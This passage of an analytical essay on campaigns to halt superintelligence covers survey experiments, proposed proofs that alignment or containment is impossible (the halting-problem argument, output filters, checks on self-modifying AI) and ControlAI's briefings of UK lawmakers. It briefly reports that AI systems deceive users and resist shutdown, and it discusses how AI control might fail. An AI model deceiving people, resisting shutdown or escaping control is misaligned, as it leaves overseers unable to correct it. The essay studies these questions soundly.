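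Carbon removal is also an imperfect comparison because it works alongside emission cuts. A country can do some of each, and every tonne removed or avoided helps. Superintelligence leaves less room for a mixture, because a halt loses most of its purpose once alignment is solved, and partial success at alignment may be worth very little. Good news about alignment should therefore reduce support for a halt by more than good news about carbon removal reduces support for cutting emissions, even among people who reason well.

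### Good news about AI

Two experiments come closer to the subject. In the Oxford study, the hopeful article lowered support for a six-month pause. The other experiment was larger but concerned AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or one of four short texts. Two texts described how AI could save energy and two described how much it uses. In each pair, one came from a scientist and the other from a journalist.

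The texts had a large effect on what people expected. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive texts raised belief that AI would benefit the environment by about 21 points, and the negative texts lowered it by about 29. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. From 42 in the control group on a similar scale, it rose by 5.4 points with the negative texts and fell by 4.2 with the positive ones.

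Brodeur and colleagues list lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages in their abstract, but the combined result for the two positive texts isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even on the more lenient one-sided test (p = 0.069). Only the journalist's version had a significant effect, lowering support by 6 points (p = 0.034). If the combined estimate is right, an average reader of good news would still have supported regulation at about 37 points. Good news raised support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points, so it made people much keener on the technology but not much less willing to regulate it.

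Some of this may carry over to warnings about superintelligence, since participants seemed to treat different kinds of AI as one thing. Good news about AI in buildings made them more willing to pay for a chatbot. But higher electricity use and human extinction are different dangers, and nobody in the experiment had to choose between a technical fix and a halt. A participant who learned that AI saves energy also had a good reason to want less environmental regulation of it. The experiment measures the effect of good news but can't separate wishful thinking from a sensible change of mind.

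### Separating hope from wishful thinking

An experiment could test whether people judge technical evidence more favorably when the alternative is more unwelcome. All participants would read the same report of a real alignment result, including its weaknesses. Half would then read about a halt to AI development that delayed new medicines by decades and put every advanced chip under government control. The other half would read about a narrower halt that left medical research and home computers alone. Participants would then estimate the chance that an independent team could reproduce the result, and they would be paid for accuracy.

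How burdensome a halt would be doesn't affect whether an alignment technique works, so if people facing the burdensome halt rated the technique more likely to work, they would believe it partly because they wanted it to be true. Researchers would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two groups. They should also run a smaller version with government officials and AI company staff. Both have more influence over a halt than the public does, and the company staff also have more to lose from one.

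A second experiment would change the evidence instead. Some participants would read about a successful alignment result, some about a failure and some about neither. All would then say how many years they expect alignment to take, how soon they expect superintelligence, whether they think a halt could be enforced, and whether they would support a temporary halt or a permanent ban. If good news reduced support for a temporary halt mainly among people who now expected alignment to be solved before superintelligence arrived, they would be reasoning sensibly from their beliefs, and advocates of a halt would have to persuade them that the evidence is weaker than it looks. If support fell just as much among people who still expected superintelligence to arrive decades before a solution, the good news would be reassuring them in a way their own forecasts don't justify.

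## Whether a proof that alignment is impossible would change the response

A proof that alignment is impossible might strengthen support for a halt, if good news about alignment can weaken it. In *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, Jeffs (2023) suggests a prize of perhaps $10 million for such a proof. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might start a reaction that spread through the air and killed everything on Earth, but they calculated that it wouldn't. Jeffs asks what would have happened if they had found that it would.

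Governments in that world would have had to secure the uranium, watch for enrichment plants and punish anyone who ran one, but humanity might have survived. If the physicists had never done the calculation, everyone would have died at the first test in July 1945. Jeffs argues that a clear enough proof about AI would likewise give governments far more power to restrain companies and each other.

An impossibility proof could halt AI development only if alignment is in fact impossible, someone proves it, other people accept the proof, and those people can stop the builders. The first condition is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's, which is that nobody will manage alignment in time. The reader of Demaree's post who wanted supercomputers dismantled if alignment was impossible had granted every condition except the last, because they saw no way that governments would coordinate.

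When readers raised objections, Jeffs asked for something weaker, a proof that nobody can guarantee human control as AI becomes ever more intelligent. This makes the comparison with the bomb less apt, because such a proof would not establish how probable a disaster is, while a calculation that the atmosphere will ignite predicts one.

### Why physicists could answer their question

Hans Bethe led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he recalled that Robert Oppenheimer had considered the "terrible possibility" by 1942, and that several scientists then did the calculations and ruled it out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out a detailed version of them in a 1946 report.

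A fire spreads only if the burning part produces heat faster than it loses it. In air, the reaction the three physicists feared most was the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse readily only at enormous temperatures. The physicists estimated how fast fusion would produce energy at each temperature and compared that with how fast the hot air would lose it. The air would lose energy mainly through electrons, which take energy from the fast-moving nuclei and radiate it. This radiation escapes because air is very transparent to it.

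The losses were larger at every temperature, by a factor of thousands at the lower temperatures and about 1.6 near 100 billion degrees. No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres, because the particles that carry the energy would otherwise escape before heating more nitrogen. In a passage that Inside Science quotes, the report says the bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres, and that another kind of energy loss would stop the reaction even then.

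The physicists could answer whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere by comparing how fast fusion would release energy with how fast that energy would be lost. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, but the size of a nucleus puts a rough ceiling on it. The physicists assumed that every collision energetic enough to bring two nuclei together caused fusion, and that each fusion released as much energy as the most dangerous reaction could. The losses were still larger, so they didn't need the missing measurement. Nobody has identified two such quantities to compare for superintelligence, and assuming the worst case there means assuming a machine that is able and motivated to kill everyone, which is the very thing in question.

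Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still called "further work on the subject highly desirable", because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that the sea could ignite only if it held about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb had a yield of 20 million megatons. A proof that alignment is impossible would be most useful if it also stated the conditions it depends on, because engineers would then know which conditions a safe design has to avoid.

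### From halting to harm

The best-known mathematical result about controlling AI comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. It relies on the halting problem, the problem of working out whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would be such a procedure:

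1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect harm checker. For any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then runs a routine that is certain to harm people.
3. The new program reaches the harmful routine only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T halts on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
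4. Give the new program to the harm checker. The answer reveals whether T halts on I.
5. The same trick works for every T and I, so the harm checker would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so no perfect harm checker exists.

For example, T might test the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have believed since the eighteenth century that there is no such number, but nobody has proved it. The new program is deadly if such a number exists and harmless otherwise, so a perfect harm checker would have to settle the question.

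Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a superintelligence whenever it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. They conclude that containment is impossible because it would require a perfect harm checker, which cannot exist. Rice's theorem, a more general result, extends the difficulty to almost any question about what programs do, including whether a program is superintelligent.

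### Why some programs can still be safe

The theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is right about every program, but it allows a cautious one that sometimes answers "don't know". An operator could run only the programs that the cautious checker approved, and would lose some harmless ones. A checker that rejected everything would be safe but useless, so the open question is whether any superintelligence could pass a checker strict enough to trust. One reader of Jeffs's post pointed out that people routinely prove that particular programs halt, and that nearly all useful software is of a kind that can be proved to halt.

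In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can write a general test for alignment, and recommend building AI from parts and operations already proven safe. They also describe a filter, a second program that checks each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless reply. As long as the AI always finishes its computation, every output of the filtered system passes the check.

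The filter can be no more reliable than the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that writing the judge is the main difficulty in practice. An AI that acts repeatedly could also do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. Testing every possible input instead is feasible only for tiny systems. A 20-bit input has about a million possible values, but a 1,000-character message, at eight bits per character, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸. So their paper shows that the theorem doesn't rule out safe systems, but not how to build a safe superintelligence.

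Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricted programs would help, because a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. The first reason is weak, since programmers write provably well-behaved software in general-purpose languages. The second is better, because proving an AI harmless would require a precise definition of harm and a reliable model of how the AI's actions affect people. But this practical difficulty would exist even without the theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people use smartphones every day without a formal guarantee that an app won't start a nuclear war, though they think it unclear whether the same "practical safety" would hold for a superintelligence. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, also points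 out that the theorem does not rule out practical safety work.

A more recent attempt concerns AI that rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, allows that someone might verify a fixed system at one moment, but argues that no procedure can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether it will stay safe after its next rewrite. A second AI supervising the first would also need verifying, and so would a third. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee of safety.

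That isn't true of every program. A program could rewrite itself each minute so that it outputs 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. Its behaviour would never stop changing, yet anybody could prove that it will never output a negative number. Gumbau Mezquita could reply that this program isn't generally intelligent, but he would then have to show that general intelligence makes a guarantee impossible, and a theorem about arbitrary programs doesn't show that. His paper is a single-author preprint, and other researchers may close this gap.

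### Broader arguments that control is impossible

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has long argued that people cannot control advanced AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that powerful systems cannot be contained, but he acknowledges that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs". Much of his case concerns the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in a solution, and he says that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that controlling AGI is possible.

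He is right that optimists haven't proved that control is possible, but that doesn't show it is impossible. Engineers often learn that something can be done by doing it, which is the method Yudkowsky considers too dangerous here. Limits on prediction also don't automatically limit control, since a thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting when anyone will open the window.

Remmelt Ellen, who developed his argument with his mentor Forrest Landry, goes further and predicts extinction. He considers AI machinery that learns, maintains itself and makes its own parts without human help. Some parts will happen to change their surroundings in ways that help them last or multiply, so those parts will become more common. Machines can work at temperatures and pressures that would kill people, and making them takes chemicals that are toxic to us. Ellen argues that, over a long enough time, the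 machinery would reshape the planet into conditions that suit it, whatever goals its designers had given it. To prevent this, the AI would have to detect, predict and correct the effects of its own parts throughout the environment. He thinks no control system could keep up, partly because an AI that is still learning can't predict what it will learn next.

If Ellen's argument worked, it would come much closer than anything Alfonseca and colleagues proved to a calculation that the atmosphere will ignite. But the evolution it describes needs copies that differ from each other and pass on their differences. A machine that copied its designs almost perfectly and destroyed faulty copies might slow the process enormously. Ellen writes that the question is whether the available control exceeds the control required. The physicists made a similar comparison in 1946, but nobody has estimated either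 amount of control.

In the discussion of Jeffs's post, Ellen proposed calling an AI unaligned if its continued existence eventually makes the world unsurvivable for humans. One reader objected that this was an English sentence with no connection to mathematical objects. Landry replied that people could formalise the terms, but he didn't produce the formal proof. Yampolskiy's broader claims have a similar problem. Gumbau Mezquita, who agrees with him on much, describes Yampolskiy's concept of unverifiability as broad and informal. Researchers accept the undecidability theorem, but Landry's and Yampolskiy's wider arguments don't have the same standing.

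The strongest claim, that no aligned superintelligence can exist, also has a plausible counterexample. Another reader suggested simulating the wisest and most moral people at 10,000 times normal speed. Jeffs replied that they might go wrong at 20,000 or 30,000 times, when they had more power and new temptations, and Ellen objected that silicon differs from living tissue. Both are fair reasons to doubt that the simulation would stay safe, but a proof of impossibility would have to show that it could not stay safe.

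Governments would have reason to respond differently depending on what somebody had proved:

| Claim | Present status | What it would give a government reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| No checker can judge every possible program correctly | Proved | Avoid relying on a universal checker |
| Nobody can prove any superintelligence safe | Unproved | Halt, if it requires proof before building |
| Every superintelligence will eventually kill everyone | Unproved and disputed | Ban superintelligence permanently |

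### The senator and the chief executive

Jeffs imagines a senator confronting an AI company's chief executive with a proof that nobody can ever guarantee human control, and asking whether the executive is consciously working to replace humanity. Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who also blogs about AI risks, wrote the executive's answer. The executive says the proof's assumptions don't apply to his company, because its engineers make sure that one of them is false and another is "pure science-fiction". Von Wendt thinks a proof would help only a little, because it would have to rely on concepts such as superintelligence that opponents could dismiss. Jeffs accepted the objection and planned to revise the proposal by working backwards from that exchange.

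Calling the assumptions speculative is the weaker of the executive's two replies. Suppose a theorem shows that catastrophe is certain if three independent assumptions hold, and a government thinks each has an 80% chance of being true of the company's system. The probability that all three hold is then about 51%, far above the 9% threshold at which the single builder should refuse to build. To get below that threshold by doubt alone, the company would have to lower the probability of each assumption to less than 45%, which takes more than calling it speculative. The other reply, that the theorem doesn't cover the company's system, would be a good one if it were true, and inspectors could check it. For example, if the theorem covered only AI that rewrites itself without human approval, they could check that people approve every change.

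An impossibility theorem might push companies towards designs it doesn't cover, which would help only if those designs were safer. One reader worried that a result about one type of AI would be like warning people not to build atomic bombs while leaving hydrogen bombs available.

This arithmetic applies only to a proof of catastrophe. A proof that nobody can guarantee safety would have much less effect, because a government that puts the risk at 5% already knows it has no guarantee. A commenter on Jeffs's post made this point, doubting that a lack of mathematical certainty would stop a developer who felt 99.9% sure of safety. The commenter added that if the world did insist on proof of safety before anyone launched a superintelligence, campaigners would already have mostly won.

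The history of the atomic bomb suggests that proving alignment impossible might not change how people respond. In 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, worried that an underwater nuclear test might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but thought the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe was very weak. His warning reached General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, but the test went ahead. Inside Science also recounts a story from the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, in which the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't say for certain that a chain reaction would stay under control, and Hitler was "plainly not delighted". But Germany had mostly given up on the bomb by 1942, largely for logistical reasons.

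### Who would believe it

Computers can check every step of a fully formal proof, but people have to judge whether its definitions describe the AI that companies are building. Most legislators would depend on experts for that judgment, and many of the best-qualified experts work for those companies.

The atmospheric calculation didn't end public argument either. In 1959 the novelist Pearl S. Buck reported in a magazine article that the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, but that it was slightly lower. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in 1975 and warned that a bomb might still ignite the air or the sea. Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Dudley answered with new scenarios, and his warning drew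 enough attention that the director of the Livermore laboratory had to respond to an official request to reassess the risk. The weapons programme continued throughout, partly because specialists almost all agreed. A proof about AI would need similar agreement to withstand objections from companies with money at stake.

People who accept a theorem can draw opposite lessons from it. One reader of Jeffs's post cited Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu's proof that supply and demand can balance in every market at once under very demanding conditions. Some people concluded that this ideal was irrelevant to real economies, and others took the proof as support for free markets.

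A small version of Jeffs's experiment has already happened. In January 2021 the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the peer-reviewed paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, and one of Germany's leading research organisations publicised it under the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. CSER noted that it got a lot of press attention. Companies kept building more capable AI. This is weak evidence of how people would respond to a stronger theorem, because critics could correctly say that this one left room for safe systems. But it does show that a proof with an alarming title doesn't change policy by itself.

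A proof could have more influence between rival governments. The United States and China have little reason to trust each other's statements about the danger, but mathematicians in both countries can check the same proof. If both governments accepted that it applied to real systems, each would know that the other had good reason to stop. That could supply much of the common knowledge that cooperation in an assurance game requires.

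An accident would probably affect the public more than a proof would. Von Wendt thinks the main problem is that so many people don't realise, or won't admit, that AI could become uncontrollable soon. An accident would make that risk visible, and people could understand it without a definition of superintelligence. Engagious's focus groups reacted strongly to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, after executives' warnings had failed to convince the conservatives among them.

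After an accident, a company can fix the fault that caused it, and many people will reasonably see the repair as progress. A proof that alignment is impossible for real systems would show that no repair could be enough. But campaigners might still need an accident to interest anyone outside mathematics in the proof.

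## How legislators respond when briefed in person

Many legislators will agree to a 45-minute meeting about AI, though few will work through a proof. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has held such meetings in several countries. The fullest account is *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, usually with a colleague. Lawmakers attended 126, and the other 14 were for staff alone. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

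In an earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) explains how she opened the conversation. If she just said that AI could cause extinction, a lawmaker would ask how, and a campaigner has little authority to answer. So she brought the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads called reducing the extinction risk a global priority, and let the lawmaker read the signatures. Some remarked that even Bill Gates had signed. She then explained that engineers grow modern AI instead of writing it line by line, and pointed out that the makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft have to show that their products are safe first. As lawmakers learned more about the subject, ControlAI also argued for prohibiting superintelligence, on the grounds that nobody can develop it safely.

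### The statement and its signatories

ControlAI asked each lawmaker to support a short public statement. It begins by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Signatories then agree that specialised AI boosts growth and public services, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and that the UK can secure the benefits and reduce the risks by keeping its promise to regulate the most powerful AI.

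By May 2025, García Martínez had briefed just over 70 lawmakers, and one in three of them, or about 23, supported the statement. According to a later assessment that lgonza co-wrote, the success rate was about 48.5% and 125 lawmakers had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

The first rate is the share of all lawmakers met who gave public support. The second counts only meetings with lawmakers who did not already support the campaign, and leaves out anyone who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the meeting began. Both differ from the 78% obtained by dividing the 125 signatories by the 160 meetings. If all 160 had been first meetings with people who had yet to sign, a rate of 48.5% would mean about 78 signatures, so at least about 47 people must have signed some other way. lgonza attributes only 5 to 10 signatures to emails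 from constituents. Colleagues and ControlAI's own emails may explain many of the others.

If the two rates are comparable, about 60% of the briefings after May 2025 succeeded. But some lawmakers sign months after they meet a campaigner, and each late signature raises the overall rate even if later briefings were no more persuasive.

A lawmaker who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could agree with every line of the statement. It mentions extinction only when reporting other people's views, and it contains no probability or call for a halt. Someone who accepts the near-certainty claim might even hesitate over the ending, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't think ordinary regulation would make superintelligence safe. For Labour members, signing also meant little more than asking their own government to keep a promise.

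Supporters back the campaign for mixed reasons. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords and one of its leading figures, told Ahmed that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). She also complained that Britain relies entirely on American and Chinese AI models, and said success would include serious investment in British ones.

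In September 2026, after a summer of alarming AI incidents, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back a bill to ban superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That was about three-quarters of the number at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. Even asking for a ban doesn't show that a lawmaker thinks catastrophe is nearly certain, since a much lower risk can be reason enough not to build superintelligence.

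### Surprise, doubt and "what can I do about it?"

García Martínez found that 80–85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. One staffer told her ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes." MPs typically have three to five staff, most of them busy with constituency work, so lawmakers welcomed the chance to ask basic questions.

By her account, legislators were most surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive their users or resist being shut down, no engineer has programmed them to. A lawmaker who assumes that somebody wrote the behaviour into the software will naturally assume that somebody can delete it. Learning otherwise takes away one reason to expect an easy technical fix, though engineers may still be able to train the behaviour away.

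Others doubted that the danger would get that far. One parliamentarian said that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably risky. Some suspected that technology executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. García Martínez replied that scientists and former employees had given the same warnings, some at great personal sacrifice. Still others accepted the danger but saw no hope of governing it, since nobody had managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet.

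One parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do. This is the problem of response efficacy again, though an MP has far more influence than an ordinary voter. After that, García Martínez began suggesting practical steps earlier in her briefings. MPs can question ministers, speak in debates or propose amendments. Several later did, including a group that sought emergency powers to shut down AI systems.

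When ControlAI showed its draft to staffers and MPs, they said nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians eventually signed one. The staffers and MPs may have been right about a blunter text, because the final one let lawmakers repeat an expert warning without making the claim themselves. Their advice also shows how a parliament can stay silent on a danger that many members would be willing to discuss, if each thinks the others would find the subject embarrassing.

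### From ten supporters to a hundred

The first supporters were the hardest to find, because signing a nearly empty list felt politically risky. The list grew steadily from about 10 supporters to between 40 and 50 as García Martínez gave more briefings. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and names came in faster for the same effort.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a similar process in 1978. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose a campaign gives ten briefings a month. Of the lawmakers it briefs, 20% will sign an empty list, another 20% will sign once there are 10 names, 30% will sign once there are 40, and the rest never will.

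| Month | Briefings so far | Names from briefings and earlier joiners | Names once waiting lawmakers join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| 15 | 150 | 105 | 105 |

The first 50 briefings produce 10 immediate signatures and the last 50 produce 35, although the campaigner's argument hasn't improved. Another 40 people sign later without a second briefing, once the list reaches the length they were waiting for.

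In the model, the number of briefings needed depends heavily on how many lawmakers will go first. If only 5% would sign an empty list, and the other 15% never would, reaching ten names would take 200 briefings, or 20 months. Early refusals are also weak evidence, because even when 20% of lawmakers are willing to go first, there is a 33% chance that the first five all refuse. García Martínez drew a similar lesson from the prediction about "extinction". Before acting on feedback, she now asks how many people it came from.

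In this model, a lawmaker who signs after 40 colleagues have signed heard the same case as the first signer, but may be signing only because it has become safe. Later signatures are therefore weaker evidence that the argument convinced anyone. They still have political value, because a public list lets every lawmaker see what the others are prepared to say, which is the common knowledge that ControlAI set out to create.

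The pattern ControlAI reports fits the model, but anyone can choose thresholds to fit a curve, and other things changed over the same months. García Martínez credits part of the growth to sexualised deepfakes, which made AI's harms harder to ignore, and to visibly faster progress in AI. She also got better at explaining the subject. To separate these causes, ControlAI could show the current list of supporters to a random half of the lawmakers it briefs. If thresholds matter, that half should sign more often than the other, even though both have seen the same news.

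### Congress and Canada

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, is the earliest detailed American account. Orpheus, who worked at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement, met congressional staffers 50 to 70 times in May and June 2023. Orpheus expected some of them to laugh at the idea of extinction, but most were open-minded and keen to learn. Several said they already worried about something like Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

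Few staffers planned to act. A typical staffer was glad that somebody else was working on the problem. About 10% of offices were considering legislation on AI, and Orpheus judged that about four staffers both cared a lot about extinction and could help to pass a bill. That is a success rate of less than one in ten meetings, compared with one in three for ControlAI's early briefings, but ControlAI was only looking for signatures, while Orpheus wanted committed allies. Orpheus rarely emphasised superintelligence or loss of control, and mentioned them in a longer list of dangers. The meetings are therefore evidence that staffers would listen to talk of catastrophe, but not of how they would react to the full argument that it is nearly certain.

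Many staffers asked for draft legislation, which Orpheus didn't have. ControlAI's founder, Miotti, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the organisation has since given a draft bill to congressional offices in both parties. On its page about its American work, ControlAI reports briefing over 100 "members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025 and asking them for a global prohibition. Most of them were staff. lgonza counts 18 members of Congress, along with staff at more than 90 offices, over about nine months. In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about the same time, and several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. Neither the American nor the Canadian record includes a success rate to compare with the British ones.

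American lawmakers have also voiced concern about AI at events where campaigners weren't the only speakers. Carrier Management (2026) describes a discussion at which Eli Crane, a Republican congressman, asked a panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". One panellist answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us". Mark Beall, of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security. Beall also testified at a hearing where Representative Dusty Johnson said he suspected that the evidence had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Such alarm doesn't commit legislators to supporting a halt, because they could leave either meeting more afraid of losing a race to China than of winning it.

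### Surveys by people with nothing to sign

Researchers have rarely surveyed politicians about AI, and the best study concerns local officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

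These officials changed their views without a campaign briefing them one by one, so some British lawmakers would probably have become more worried even without ControlAI's briefings. That makes it harder to credit the briefings with all of ControlAI's growth. But the officials worried mostly about surveillance, misinformation and jobs, and those worries may lead to very different laws than a fear of extinction would. Only 30% of the officials felt informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 52% did not.

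Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov poll for a policy network, found that 44% of British MPs felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The second figure supports García Martínez's impression that lawmakers knew little about the subject before she arrived.

*What Washington Says About AGI* examines what politicians say without being asked, and finds that roughly 20 members of Congress, fewer than 4%, take AGI seriously in public. Some, including the Republicans Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, discuss the danger of losing an AI race to China but not the danger of extinction. The count is rough because one language model searched for the statements and another scored them, and the paper warns that politicians constantly change their minds. It finds no partisan divide, and García Martínez likewise thought that a lawmaker's background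 mattered more than party.

### How far to trust ControlAI's record

Outsiders can check who has publicly supported the statement, but they depend mostly on ControlAI for information about the meetings. García Martínez gave the briefings she reports on, and lgonza's assessment takes the campaign's figures from ControlAI's impact report, website and staff. The assessment, which recommends giving ControlAI more money, declares a conflict of interest. Its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on a draft.

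The success rates also apply only to lawmakers who agreed to meet. About 46 of the 125 signatories were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. Those who ignored the invitations were probably less interested in AI, less worried about it or busier, so the rates don't imply that half of all MPs would sign after a briefing. Once supporters began to introduce their friends, the lawmakers being briefed may have been more sympathetic than earlier ones, which alone could have raised the success rate.

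García Martínez and Orpheus both warn that politicians and their staff rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, and both put more trust in actions, such as introductions to colleagues. A signature is also better evidence of persuasion than a compliment, but lawmakers sign many things, and neither campaigner measured what anyone believed before and after the meeting.

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians, or around 45 a year. ControlAI won 125 in sixteen months, counted from December 2024, although its first briefings were in September. The ranking changes if only MPs count. ControlAI then gained about three a month, while the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union,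 gained about seven. That campaign had Boris Johnson's support within ten days and a public already in favour. For about three policy advisers with an unfamiliar subject and no contacts, ControlAI's result is still impressive.

Most of its signatories are not ministers. Ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one. lgonza concedes that the comparison is lopsided, since ControlAI mainly approached backbenchers. But ministers have much more power to change policy, and they mostly heard from companies with a stake in building AI. The briefings are good evidence that ordinary legislators will listen to a warning of extinction, but much weaker evidence of how ministers would respond.

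### Whether the exact probability matters to officials

The lawmakers in these accounts asked about China, innovation, deepfakes and what they could do. That fits one AI safety forum commenter's claim that policymakers care much less about exact probabilities of catastrophe than AI safety researchers do. The commenter predicted that if the US government sincerely believed AI companies had a 25% chance of killing everyone, it would send FBI agents after them at once. On this view, it would be enough for officials to believe the 25% figure, without anyone persuading them that the risk is 95%.

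That is plausible for a decision not to build, since both figures are far above the 9% threshold in the earlier example of a single government. It is less plausible for expensive enforcement, because the halt in that example would be worth 3.78 at a 95% risk but only 0.7 at 25%, too little to justify an enforcement cost of 1.

The commenter suggested a poll asking national security officials at what probability of extinction they would support each of several measures, but hadn't commissioned it. A better version would give each official a single probability, such as 1%, 10%, 25% or 95%, because people asked to name their own threshold may pick a round number. The measures should range from safety tests to the seizure of data centres. If the commenter is right, support would jump at some probability below 25% and then level off, even for the harshest measures. With 100 officials for each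 probability, the poll could reliably detect differences in support of about 20 percentage points. Recruiting 400 serving officials would be difficult. Former officials would be easier to recruit, but they may think differently from serving ones.

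## How governments and companies responded to public warnings

A public warning reaches voters, journalists, companies and foreign governments at once. Many of them reply on the record, whereas a lawmaker can forget a private briefing without anyone noticing. This section compares four episodes between 2023 and 2026 that differ in who gave the warning, how strong the claim was, what else had just happened and what anyone did afterwards.

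### Two warnings in 2023

On 29 March 2023, *Time* published an article by Yudkowsky headlined "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, two weeks earlier, and the Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky declined to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present circumstances, everyone on Earth would most likely die. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike.

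The next day a Fox News correspondent read the article's starkest line to the White House press secretary, and people in the briefing room laughed. No government took up the proposal. Many critics focused on the airstrikes and treated the article as a call for violence, although Yudkowsky was describing how states would enforce an agreement.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but gave no probability and proposed no policy. According to Roll Call's *Experts say AI poses ‘extinction’ level of risk*, more than 350 researchers, executives and engineers signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google to speak about the dangers, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

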